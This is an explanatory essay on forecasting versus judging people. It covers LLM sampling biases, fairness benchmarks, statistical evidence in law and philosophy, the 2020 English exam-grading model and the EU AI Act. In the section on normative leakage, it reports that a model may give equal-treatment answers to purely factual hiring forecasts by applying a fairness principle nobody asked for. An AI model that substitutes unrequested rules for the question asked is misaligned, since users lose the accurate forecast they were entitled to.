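People also blend what is likely with what is ideal. A team that included Joshua Knobe asked people how many hours of television a person watches in a day on average, how many would be ideal, and what number came to mind. The mean answers were 3.38 hours for the average, 1.63 for the ideal and 2.87 for the number that came to mind, which is about 29 per cent of the way from the average to the ideal.

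In 2024 a group of computer scientists reported the first evidence of a similar drift in language models. They published a fuller version in 2025 as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues). Their cleanest test used an invented activity called "glubbing". They showed a model 100 figures for how many hours people glub, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, and gave each figure a grade. Grades rose with hours in one version, fell with hours in another, and were highest near the mean in a third. They then asked the model for the average and, separately, for a sample figure.

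The samples averaged 46.7 when more was better and 36.5 when less was better, although the prompt never told the model to aim for a good grade. In both versions, the samples differed significantly from the model's own estimates of the average. There was no significant difference in the third version, and random grades produced no significant shift.

The model's ideals often differed from people's. On the 40 everyday topics from the study of people, the model gave an ideal of zero for 19, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. For example, people put the ideal share of high-school students who drink under age at about 14 per cent, and the model put it at zero. Across topics, the strength and direction of the pull in the model had almost no correlation with the pull in people (−0.02).

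The later version of the work covered 500 concepts and 15 models. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that the pull towards the ideal grew with the size of the model and with training on instructions and approval. In one test, GPT-4 played a doctor and recommended recovery times. These were shorter than average more often than chance would explain, in line with its shorter ideal recovery time. A hospital that planned its capacity around these recommendations could run out of beds.

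### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Part of this drift may come from language models' general difficulty in sampling from distributions they can describe. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, however, it gave 70 and 30 per cent. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of attempts.

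Jang and colleagues measured the fault as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. A model that always answers A has an error of 0.30. In the OLMo-2 family of open models, the average error was 0.24 after the first training on text and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.44. That fits the account of approval training, but approval can't be the only cause, because a Mistral model tuned on example answers, with no approval stage, also did much worse than its untuned version.

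A model that keeps giving the same number will seem to drift towards an ideal whenever that number is on the ideal side of the average. In the 2024 tests on everyday topics, the researchers also set the model to give only its most probable answer. Its sample was then between 2 and 4 for more than half of the topics, including the number of calories a person eats in a day, so these answers look more like a default than an ideal. The glubbing result is harder to explain this way, because the grades still moved the answer at that setting, to 47 in one direction and 42 in the other.

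If Haruka's chance of becoming an engineer is 20 per cent, a chatbot asked a hundred times whether she will become one might say no every time, and counting the answers would put her chance at zero. It is better to ask once for a percentage. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans. The error was 0.46 when the model played 100 different people and the researchers added up the replies. It fell to 0.22, which is still large, when they asked the model directly for the distribution of opinion.

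### Tests that reward ignoring groups

Developers often check for bias by changing the group a prompt mentions and seeing whether the answer changes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such tests into three types. Descriptive tests concern the world as it is. Normative tests concern what should happen, so they depend on a value, such as the view that lenders should ignore race. Correlation tests don't specify which of these the answer should reflect. In one example, a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and researchers compare the occupations. If the model describes more men than women as engineers, the difference could accurately reflect the labour market or repeat a stereotype, and the test can't show which.

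A review of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. More than half of the 37 were correlation tests. Only three both made clear what kind of answer was expected and required the model to recognize a difference between groups.

A model can score perfectly on the 32 by treating every group alike and still be useless to someone who wants to know which groups are scarce in engineering. It can also get simple facts wrong, as when Claude, according to the paper, said the military's fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

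Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight benchmarks of their own, four descriptive and four normative. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. A descriptive question asks which group was overrepresented in an occupation in 2020. A normative one asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans as management analysts, or neither. They score a model in two ways:

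DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

A is the number of differences the model gets right, and W is the number of times it distinguishes between groups when it should treat them alike. A model that gets 600 differences right and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times would score 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on the other measure. A model that always treats groups alike would score zero on DiffAware.

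People can dispute the normative answers. Someone who opposes affirmative action, for example, would choose a different answer to the question about management analysts. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose the benchmarks whose values they share. They also found that methods meant to reduce bias could make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

### Equal treatment as the easy answer

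Models do poorly on these normative questions, and the usual explanation is that they can't recognise when a difference between groups matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models often can recognise this, but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. The idea comes from Kahneman's work on people who answer an easy question in place of a hard one, as the psychology students did with Tom W.

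To test this, they split each question into two steps. The model first classified the situation as calling for equal treatment or for attention to group differences, then used that classification to choose an answer. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations. In some of the others, a method that showed the model worked examples from the same benchmark scored higher. Among the methods without such examples, including one that only explained the two principles, the two-step method scored highest in 38 combinations.

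DiffAware alone doesn't penalise a model for finding differences everywhere, so a higher score is not always an improvement. Zhang and colleagues also looked inside some of the models and found one kind of artificial neuron set that responded to instructions to attend to differences, and another that responded to instructions to treat people equally. Switching off the first kind cut correct answers on questions about differences by 17 per cent on average, and switching off the second cut correct answers on questions about equal treatment by 35 per cent. The equal-treatment neurons also tended to be more active when a model answered in a single step.

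This is decent evidence that the models can use both principles, but it doesn't show that substitution causes most of the errors. Sometimes the models defaulted to equal treatment in the first step instead of the second, and giving them the correct first answer did not always improve their final answer.

### The same applicants, asked about twice

Changing "would" to "should" in a question changes models' answers, but not always in the way it changes people's. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 450 scenes in which someone breaks a social norm, asked what onlookers would do and what they should do, and compared the results with the judgements of 871 people. People expected onlookers to gossip but thought they should not, and favoured restraint. When asked what onlookers should do, the models also moved away from gossip, but towards confronting the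 offender. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 for what family and close friends would do and 0.62 for what they should do. Even the second figure, like Delphi's 92.8 per cent, measures how well models predict people's opinions.

Bhargava and colleagues asked models both who is likely and who should be chosen, in a more controlled way. They had a language model write 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group, usually White men, and the other from a marginalised group. A typical hiring scenario involves two pharmacists with the same degree, licence and years of experience.

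For each pair, the researchers asked the model in one prompt what is most likely to happen in the real world. In another, they told it that it was the final decision-maker and asked what should happen. They ran each prompt three times on six models and took the majority result. Another model classified each answer as equal, better for the privileged person or better for the marginalised one, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.8 per cent of a sample of 720.

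They then calculated three rates:

- The normative engagement rate (NER) is the share of "should" questions that get an equal answer.
- The normative leakage rate (NLR) is the share of "likely" questions that get an equal answer.
- Normative–descriptive separation (NDS) is NER − NLR.

In hiring, GPT-5.5 gave an equal answer to all 150 "likely" questions, so its NLR was 1.00. When asked who should be picked, it treated the two candidates alike in 84 cases and chose one of them in 66. Its NER was therefore 84/150, or 0.56, and its NDS was 0.56 − 1.00 = −0.44. In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the two defendants the same outcome in only 5 per cent of its predictions but in all of its decisions, so its NDS was +0.95.

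| Model | NER, hiring | NLR, hiring | NDS, hiring | Average NDS, all six domains | Average NDS without "You must select one candidate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.26 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.03 | +0.12 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.07 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.08 | +0.47 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.89 | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
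| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

The last column affects how to read the others because, in hiring, housing and a few education scenarios, the "should" prompt ended by ordering the model to choose one candidate and the "likely" prompt did not. Without that order, GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to all the "should" questions in these scenarios, compared with 53 per cent with it. Its negative average therefore came mainly from the order to choose. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models remained because GPT-5.5 still hardly ever predicted that one person would do better than the other.

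### How order and wording change the answer

When the models had to choose between identical people, all six favoured whoever was listed first. The main tests always listed the privileged person first, so the researchers ran every scenario again with the order reversed. They scored a choice of the privileged person as +1 and of the marginalised person as −1. In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.68 when the privileged applicant was listed first and −0.91 when that applicant was listed second.

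Half the sum of these two figures, about −0.11, is the lean due to group, which slightly favours the marginalised applicant. Half the difference, about 0.80, is the lean due to position. Testing only the first order would have suggested that the model strongly preferred privileged applicants.

On a smaller set of scenarios with a simpler prompt, removing the word "should" changed each model's average NDS by less than 0.03, probably because the prompt still called the model the sole decision-maker. Removing "likely" affected some models much more, even though the prompt still said "In the real world". GPT-OSS 120B fell from 0.51 to 0.06, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to third. A recruiter who asks "Which of them gets the job?" may think the question is clearly about the facts, while the model answers as if it were making the choice.

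A foundation that wants both a forecast and a judgement about Haruka would do better to ask for them separately. For the forecast, it could ask the model how many of 100 school-leavers with her marks, interests and sex will be working as engineers at 30. The request should include her sex because it affects the odds, and the foundation can check the answer against its records. For the judgement, it should give the model the standard and ask how far she meets each part, leaving out her sex and her name. Adding names to the scenarios of Bhargava and colleagues cut the share of equal answers by about 6 percentage points, even though the prompts already stated each person's group. If the foundation compares two applicants, it should run the comparison in both orders and distrust the result if the winner changes.

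### What a separation score leaves out

A high NDS does not mean that a model can judge suitability. The two people are always equally qualified, so a model can get every "should" question right by answering "treat them the same", without reading the qualifications or weighing Haruka's circuit work against Kenji's record-keeping.

The score also does not depend on whether the predictions are accurate. A model that answered every "likely" question by picking one of the two at random would have an NLR of zero, the best possible result. In education, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted equal outcomes in 60 per cent of scenarios and usually favoured the marginalised applicant in the rest. That could be the kind of drift that Sivaprasad and colleagues describe, or it could reflect what the model has learned about admissions policies. The scenarios are invented, so there are no real outcomes to check the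 predictions against.

The benchmark also counts a cautious answer as leakage, a failure to separate the two questions. Suppose employers interview 10 of every 100 privileged applicants and 9 of every 100 equally qualified marginalised ones. It is correct to say that the privileged applicant is slightly more likely to get an interview, but it is also reasonable to say that the two are about equally likely. GPT-5.5's 150 equal answers in hiring could come from this kind of caution or from applying a fairness principle that nobody asked for. Asking it for the two interview rates would help to show which.

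The benchmark also assumes that equal treatment is the right answer when qualifications are equal. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action might prefer the marginalised candidate, but argue that NDS is still meaningful on that view because it ignores which candidate a model favours. But a model that always predicted the privileged candidate would win and always chose the marginalised one would have an NDS of zero, because it would never give an equal answer to either question. It would get the same score if it gave identical answers to both questions. Claude Opus 4.6 did reverse its choice between the two questions in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, and none of those reversals counts towards its NDS.

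### Should a typical engineer match the workforce?

When someone asks a model for a story or picture of an engineer, the model has to make the character a man or a woman, even though the request involves no forecast or decision about a real person. Over thousands of requests, these choices form a pattern that people may call biased, but they need something to compare it with.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0 per cent of US chief executives and 49.8 per cent of residents, and an equal split between men and women would be 50 per cent. All six models exceeded all three figures, but a model that produced 40 per cent would have too many women by the first figure and too few by the other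 two. We can't tell from data about chief executives which figure is right.

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to use a figure as a target must first make and defend four choices.

| Choice | What they chose |
|---|---|
| What the characters are for | To portray public life today, with each main character counting once |
| Whose representation counts | People who live in the place named in the prompt |
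| How to divide the shares | Equally among those people |
| Which data to use | Statistics on the resident population |

They reject workforce shares as the default because those shares result partly from unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. Even an accurate count of who holds a job is no reason to give fictional characters the same distribution. Matching the workforce requires a separate aim, such as simulating the labour market or reconstructing the past. Google's Gemini once produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, although a picture of a historical army has to match the army's actual makeup. Wang and colleagues give this as an example of the same confusion.

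The results depend heavily on the target with which the models' characters are compared. Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters across 12 places and six roles. In half of the prompts, they told the models to state each character's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They then measured how far the characters differed from the residents in ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and chance variation would account for only about 0.03. Comparing the same characters with equal shares for every category, instead of the resident shares, changed the individual comparisons by about 0.3 on average.

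Equal shares depend on how the categories are defined. Christians get a third of the characters if the categories are Christian, Muslim and no religion, but half if Christians are split into Catholics and Protestants. Shares based on the resident population avoid this problem, but they assume that naming a country makes its whole population the relevant group. Zheng and colleagues say this assumption can be challenged, and that characters can still be stereotyped when the proportions are right.

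Their prompts asked for "a CEO", whereas asking for a "typical" CEO seems to call for a match with the people who now do the job. But since most engineers in Japan are men, a model that always draws the most common kind would produce 100 men in 100 pictures, which doesn't match the workforce either. To show 18 women in 100, as in Japan's engineering faculties, the model would have to vary its answers in the right proportions, and the models that Jang and colleagues tested were bad at that. A picture service could pick the character's sex at random before prompting the model, but somebody would still have to choose the percentage of women.

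Asking a model for a "typical" teacher may also produce a rather good one. In another of the 2024 tests, a model rated short descriptions, such as one of a competent but uninspiring high-school teacher, on how average, how ideal, and how good or typical an example each was. In 39 of 46 cases, the example rating was shifted from the average rating towards the ideal rating.

The number of women a picture should show can depend on its purpose. An illustration of who studied engineering in Japan in 2025 should show 18 women in every 100 students. There is good reason to show more in a careers leaflet for Haruka's school, because girls avoid fields that seem to be for boys.

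## Deciding about one person from group frequencies

Suppose the foundation has a good label, a sensible cut-off and an accurate model that predicts who will finish an engineering degree if they get a grant. The forecasts may still differ by sex. Say that 70 per cent of women with files like Haruka's finish, compared with 80 per cent of men with such files. One grant is left, and the other candidate is Sota, a man whose file matches hers. The 10-point gap is real and relevant to what the foundation wants to know. Philosophers and courts disagree about whether the foundation may count such a gap against her.

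### Evidence with a causal link to the case

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a taxi that weaves across the road at night and forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. Mrs Smith breaks both legs, and she can't see the taxi's colour. Red Cab ran six in ten of the cabs in town that night, and Green Cab ran the rest. A civil court only has to find it more probable than not that Red Cab caused the crash, and a probability of 0.6 meets that standard. Yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay.

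Thomson also gives a criminal case, in which Tice fires 95 pellets at Summers and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell who fired it, so the probability that Tice killed him is 0.95. In a survey that Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 0.95 or less. She still expects readers to be just as uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

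She suspects that people feel the lack of individualised evidence, meaning evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact. A witness's report that the cab looked red would qualify, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence that Red Cab gave a drunken party for its drivers that evening would also qualify, because the party would explain the crash. So would evidence that a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, because his drunkenness would explain both accidents. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection to the crash.

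Individualised evidence can be statistical. A wide difference in race between a firm's workforce and the local population can count, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the firm's rejection of a particular applicant. Individualised evidence can also be less reliable than a frequency, as eyewitness testimony often is. Thomson thinks it matters for a reason other than reliability, which she illustrates with a lottery. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, so Bert has a 95 per cent chance of losing. If Alfred says "I know you will lose" and Bert throws his tickets away, Bert can complain even if he does lose, because Alfred implied that he had inside information.

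Her argument about juries runs as follows:

1. A jury knows that others will punish or charge the defendant on its word, so it may impose liability only if it would not be just luck that its verdict is true.
2. To avoid that luck, it needs evidence whose causal connection guarantees the verdict, and it must be as sure of having such evidence as the stakes require.
3. A frequency such as six cabs in ten or 95 pellets in 100 gives no guarantee.
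4. So a jury that imposes liability on a frequency alone does so unjustly, however high the frequency is.

Thomson presents this as what the supporters of individualised evidence believe, and says she has considerable sympathy with them.

The argument protects Haruka less than it might seem to. A court can dismiss a case, but the foundation has one grant and two candidates, so it must turn one down, and doing so is not a finding of guilt. The sex gap might also pass Thomson's test. If women leave engineering because lecturers treat them badly, the same treatment could cause Haruka to leave, which would make the gap more like the drunken party than the number of red cabs.

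### Why an interview generalises too

Frederick Schauer replies in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nobody can judge a person without generalising. One of his examples is a rule that airline pilots must retire at 60, although many 60-year-olds fly well. Testing each pilot's eyesight and reflexes instead would still involve generalising, since a slow reaction counts against a pilot only because slow reactions have been associated with bad flying in other people. The same is true of references and interviews. If all evidence about a person depends on what has happened in other cases, then "judge the individual, not the group" can't mean "don't generalise", and we can only choose between better and worse generalisations.

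Refusing to use statistics can also hide a generalisation. If the foundation scraps its model and interviews Haruka, a committee member who remembers several women dropping out may mark her down without stating a figure. Nobody could then check whether the deduction was 10 points or 30.

Thomson anticipated a version of this reply. She allows that all our evidence for causal claims may ultimately be statistical. The more often a witness mistakes other colours for red, the less sure a jury can be that the cab's colour explains what he thinks he saw. But the jury can still ask how sure it is that there is a causal connection, and the number of red cabs in town gives it no reason to think there is one. So Schauer refutes the employer who thinks an interview avoids generalising, but he doesn't show that a witness's testimony and a count of the cabs are the same sort of evidence.

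He also thinks some accurate generalisations are unfair to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who hold that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences between people.

### Whether moral stakes change what one may believe

Some philosophers think the problem starts with the belief, before anyone acts on it. According to a view called moral encroachment, how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020) defends a version of this view in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations*. Her example is someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors.

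To accept that Jones is a janitor is to stop considering that he might not be. Bolinger holds that we may do this only when our evidence is good enough given the harm a mistake would do. Here the harm would be serious, since people may repeatedly make the same mistake about Jones and others like him. The frequency also doesn't rule out that Jones is one of the exceptions. So we are not justified in accepting that he is a janitor, even if he very probably is.

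Rima Basu (2019), in *Radical Moral Encroachment*, argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. In one of her cases, almost all of a club's staff are black and almost all of its members are white, and a member assumes that a black man is on the staff. Something similar happened to the historian John Hope Franklin in 1995, when a woman at his Washington club asked him to fetch her coat. Basu argues that the risk of wronging someone raises the amount of evidence a belief needs, so a racist belief needs more evidence than a harmless one.

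Critics can agree that the woman should not have treated Franklin as she did and still hold that beliefs should be judged only by the evidence. On their view, moral standards apply to how carefully she checks and what she does.

This dispute has limited bearing on the foundation's decision. Bolinger objects to inferring "is" from "probably", but not to the probability itself. A system that records Haruka as "will not finish" makes that inference, while one that reports 70 per cent does not. But the foundation can rank 70 below 80 and give Sota the grant without believing anything about what Haruka will do, so an objection to that ranking needs different grounds.

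### Respecting a person's choices

Barbara Underwood's *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979) examines institutions, such as parole boards and lenders, that select people by predicting what they will do. She considers the objection that this fails to respect autonomy. A person can choose to act differently from others who share their features, but an institution that decides in advance from those features treats the choice as already made. The objection seems weaker if the institution uses features the person controls, since these at least reflect earlier choices.

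In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Benjamin Eidelson also starts from autonomy but reaches a more permissive conclusion. He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they can shape their own lives. Respecting someone as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have done so, and leaving room in any prediction for what they may yet choose. A decision-maker who meets both requirements may also use other true and relevant facts, including group frequencies. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, had already argued that the duty to treat people as individuals doesn't require giving up generalising.

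He gives the example of a would-be lawyer whom the bar rejects for an old criminal record, despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The foundation would make the same mistake if it looked at Haruka's sex and ignored her radios.

Eidelson's account can also require using group membership in someone's favour. He cites a field experiment in which US academics were more likely to respond to white men who asked for mentoring than to other students. If professors agreed to half of men's requests and a quarter of women's (invented rates), a man who stopped once he had two mentors would on average have made four requests, and a woman eight. An admissions office that treated two mentors as equal evidence of initiative would underrate the woman. But the law may not allow such a correction. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions, which Eidelson had discussed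 while the case was in the lower courts.

The foundation can easily meet Eidelson's condition by giving full weight to Haruka's marks and radios, even if it then subtracts 10 points because she is a woman. On his account, the foundation doesn't fail to treat her as an individual merely by subtracting the points. Eidelson recognises other possible objections, including that people may reasonably read a classification as an insult because of its history.

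His condition also covers only reasonably available evidence, and some people have less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem, which Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that predict repayment, such as an address in a better-off area, so they struggle to show that they differ from their group.

### Two features that predict equally well

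To see how much control matters, suppose the foundation's records contain four equally large groups of applicants who are otherwise alike. The table shows the share of each group who finish their degree.

| | Parents went to university | Parents did not |
|---|---|---|
| Took advanced maths | 80% | 70% (Aoi) |
| Gave up advanced maths | 70% (Daichi) | 60% |

Aoi and Daichi have the same chance of finishing. Aoi's estimate is lower because of her parents' education, which she had no say in, and Daichi's is lower because he gave up maths. If the foundation cares only about the number of graduates, it should toss a coin. If it refuses to count things people can't control, it will drop the parents' education from the model. Everyone who took maths then has an estimated chance of 75 per cent and everyone who gave it up has 65 per cent, so Aoi gets the grant.

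Eidelson's view is harder to apply. The foundation should take Daichi's decision seriously as evidence about him, but it may count Aoi's parents too, as long as it also considers what she has done. Thomson's test doesn't distinguish between the two applicants either, because both features could cause someone to drop out. Daichi may lack the maths he needs, and Aoi may have nobody at home who can advise her.

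There is a good case for preferring Aoi. Daichi could have kept his score up, and future applicants can respond to a rule about maths, whereas Aoi could not change her score however hard she worked. But control is a matter of degree. If Daichi gave up maths because the class clashed with a job that supported his family, his situation is more like Aoi's than it appears from the records. Rewarding controllable features can also intrude on people's lives. Married people might repay loans more reliably, but a bank that favoured them would put pressure on people to marry, which is none of its business.

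Control can't be a general test of what counts either. A pilot doesn't choose her eyesight, but an airline should still reject her if she can't see the runway, because the job requires good eyesight. Having educated parents isn't a requirement for engineers, and the education of Aoi's parents matters only as a clue to whether she will finish. The argument for excluding features beyond a person's control is much stronger for clues than for requirements.

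### Manhart and the true generalisation

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. It paid men and women the same monthly pension, but required women to contribute 14.84 per cent more than men because women live longer on average. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this broke the federal law against employment discrimination.

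Both sides accepted that women live longer than men on average. But the Court said that the law forbids discrimination against "any individual", and that many women die earlier than the average man. These women had taken home less pay throughout their working lives and would get nothing extra in return. The Court compared them to a tall woman applying for a job that requires height. An employer may not reject her on the grounds that women are shorter on average.

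The comparison is imperfect, because an employer can measure an applicant's height but can't know when she will die. Chief Justice Burger made this point in his partial dissent in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*. Insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843, and he thought it only rational to let employers rely on those tables.

The Department also said that without the surcharge, men would subsidise women. If everyone earned the same and men paid $100 a month, women would pay $114.84. A single rate that raised the same total would be about $102.47, so each man would pay $2.47 more and each woman $12.37 less. The Court answered that insurance always works this way, since the healthy subsidise the sick and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. It also doubted the size of the subsidy, because the plan paid benefits to surviving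 spouses, and men's wives tend to outlive women's husbands. The Department was also inconsistent, because it charged men and women equally for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer.

The Court's best argument was that a pension fund could have used racial differences in life expectancy in the same way, and no one could reasonably read the law as permitting that. In 1973 a white baby in the United States could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9.

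In Manhart, the Court still let employers use statistics about the make-up of their whole workforce to estimate what a pension plan would cost. It objected to charging an individual more because of her sex, and it left Congress to decide which classifications to forbid. That fits Schauer's view that some accurate generalisations should give way to equality. The Department would probably fail Eidelson's test as well, since there was no evidence that it had considered anything except sex, even though smoking and other habits affect how long people live. The women did not get their money back because the Court feared that retroactive awards could ruin pension funds.

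### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19. For each subject, teachers sent in a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in order. The regulator, Ofqual, thought the teachers' grades were too generous overall and used a model to adjust them. For large classes, the core of the model set the share of pupils who would get grade k:

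share = c + r · (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years. q is the share expected from this year's pupils and p is the share expected from the earlier ones, both based on the national pattern linking earlier exam results to later grades. r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were on record. The model then assigned the grades in the teachers' rank order.

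Suppose a class has 20 pupils and nobody at the school has recently got an A* in the subject. If this year's pupils had the same earlier results as their predecessors, q equals p and the share of A* grades is zero, so the top-ranked pupil can't get one, however good she is. If q is 10 per cent and p is 5 per cent, the share is 5 per cent and the class gets one A*.

On 13 August, pupils taking A-levels, the exams used for university entrance, learned that 39.1 per cent of grades were lower than their teachers had proposed and only 2.2 per cent were higher. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because the model had too little data on them, which tended to help private schools. Compared with the year before, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2 points at comprehensives.

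After protests, the government changed its policy on 17 August and gave pupils their teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher. The share of A-level grades in England at A or above rose from 27.6 per cent under the model to 38.1 per cent. In 2019 it was 25.2 per cent.

The model kept the national results close to those of earlier years, and it probably predicted how many pupils would get each grade more accurately than the teachers did. But people read a grade as a report of what one pupil can do. An exam gives individualised evidence of that in Thomson's sense, because what a pupil knows helps to explain what she writes. The grades that other pupils got at her school two years earlier have no such connection to her work. The teachers' ranking did reflect her own work, but it could only move her up or down within the grades the model had allotted to her school. The reversal removed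 that limit, but it also led to much more generous grades, which nobody had checked against an exam.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has similarly banned the sale and use of AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence and lists examples of such characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

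The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, detectives who already have camera footage and bank transfers that tie a man to a burglary may use software to help assess his part in it, but police may not use software to rank a town's residents as future burglars by their debts and cars.

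Facts "directly linked" to a crime are close to what Thomson calls individualised evidence, although the Act doesn't use her causal test. The word "solely" makes the ban narrower than her argument and closer to Eidelson's view that a profile may count alongside other things. If a system that predicts reoffending combines a profile with a person's criminal record, the Act may class it as high-risk instead of banning it. The record is at least about what the person has done, but if two people have the same record, the profile can still give one of them a higher score for living in a poorer district.

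## Whether automated systems should stop at prediction

The AI Act's ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of a suspect. A more general proposal would similarly limit any automated system that affects someone's prospects. The system would report probabilities, and people would set the standard and judge whether a person meets it.

At the foundation, the committee would choose what the model predicts, such as whether an applicant becomes an engineer. The model would estimate Haruka's chance of doing so at 70 per cent with a grant and 20 per cent without one, and show how many past applicants those figures rest on. The committee would decide how much ability, need and commitment should count, and a named member would decide on her application and give reasons. The software would not label her suitable, rank her against Sota or compare her with a cut-off, because each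 of these applies a standard. In the formula E[u(Y) | x, placed], the software would supply the probabilities of the outcomes Y, while people would choose u and account for any duties it can't represent, such as giving everyone a chance.

Limiting automated systems to prediction is stricter than keeping a "human in the loop", which often means that software recommends a decision and a person approves it. Some critics of the limit think institutions can't keep to it, some think it permits too much, and others think it forbids too much.

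### A forecast of a ruling is not a reason for it

The first argument for stopping at prediction is that people dispute standards. If the committee announces that poorer applicants come first, applicants and donors know whom to argue with, but if the same priority results from a developer's choice of label, they may not know that anybody chose it. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives the example of organ transplants, where a health service might want to save as many lives as possible or to consider how each patient came to need an organ. He argues that the move to algorithms has favoured the first kind of aim without much public awareness or debate.

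People who lose out also want reasons, which a forecast of a verdict doesn't give. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, discuss software that predicts how a court will rule, which some people want judges to consult to make their decisions more consistent. One program correctly predicted 70 per cent of US Supreme Court decisions from facts such as the kind of case, its date and the lower court it came from. Their earlier article, *The legal prediction industry* (2020), gives a simplified version of the explanation the program could offer: the court will uphold the decision because it usually does so in economic cases when John Roberts is chief justice. A company that lost its case for that reason would have nothing to argue against.

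Another program used the text of cases to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. The court finds a violation in about 76 per cent of cases, so someone who always guessed "violation" would be right slightly more often, but would miss every case in which the court found none. The phrases that best predicted a violation included "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant". When researchers trained the program only on cases older than the ones it had to predict, its accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent.

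Higher accuracy would not remove the difficulty. A program might be right in 80 cases out of 100 by getting all 60 clear cases right and half of the 40 hard ones. For a judge with a hard case, the chance that her colleagues would rule as the program predicts is then 50 per cent, not 80. To find out that the case is hard, she has to study it, which is what she would have done without the program. Bex and Prakken compare her to someone drawing from the top of an urn that holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. If he knows that the blue balls went in last and nobody shook the urn, he shouldn't bet on drawing a red one.

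Supporters of software that predicts court decisions point out that doctors consult programs that recognise skin cancer better than they do. Bex and Prakken reply that the doctor and the program do the same job, and a laboratory can check both answers by examining the cells. A judge decides a case, but the legal program predicts what a judge will decide, so correctly predicting a judge's mistake counts as a success. If every judge followed the program, its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent and the mistakes it had learned would become normal practice.

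*The legal prediction industry* is more favourable to what it calls "algorithmic experts", which estimate a fact that matters to the case, such as the chance that someone will reoffend or the nitrogen that a project will emit. This distinction suggests that the proposal makes most sense in a narrower form, which allows forecasts of outcomes but keeps forecasts of verdicts away from the person deciding. A committee can weigh Haruka's chance of becoming an engineer. The forecast that 14 of 20 readers would call her suited is also a probability, but a committee member who relied on it would be adopting other people's verdicts without knowing their reasons.

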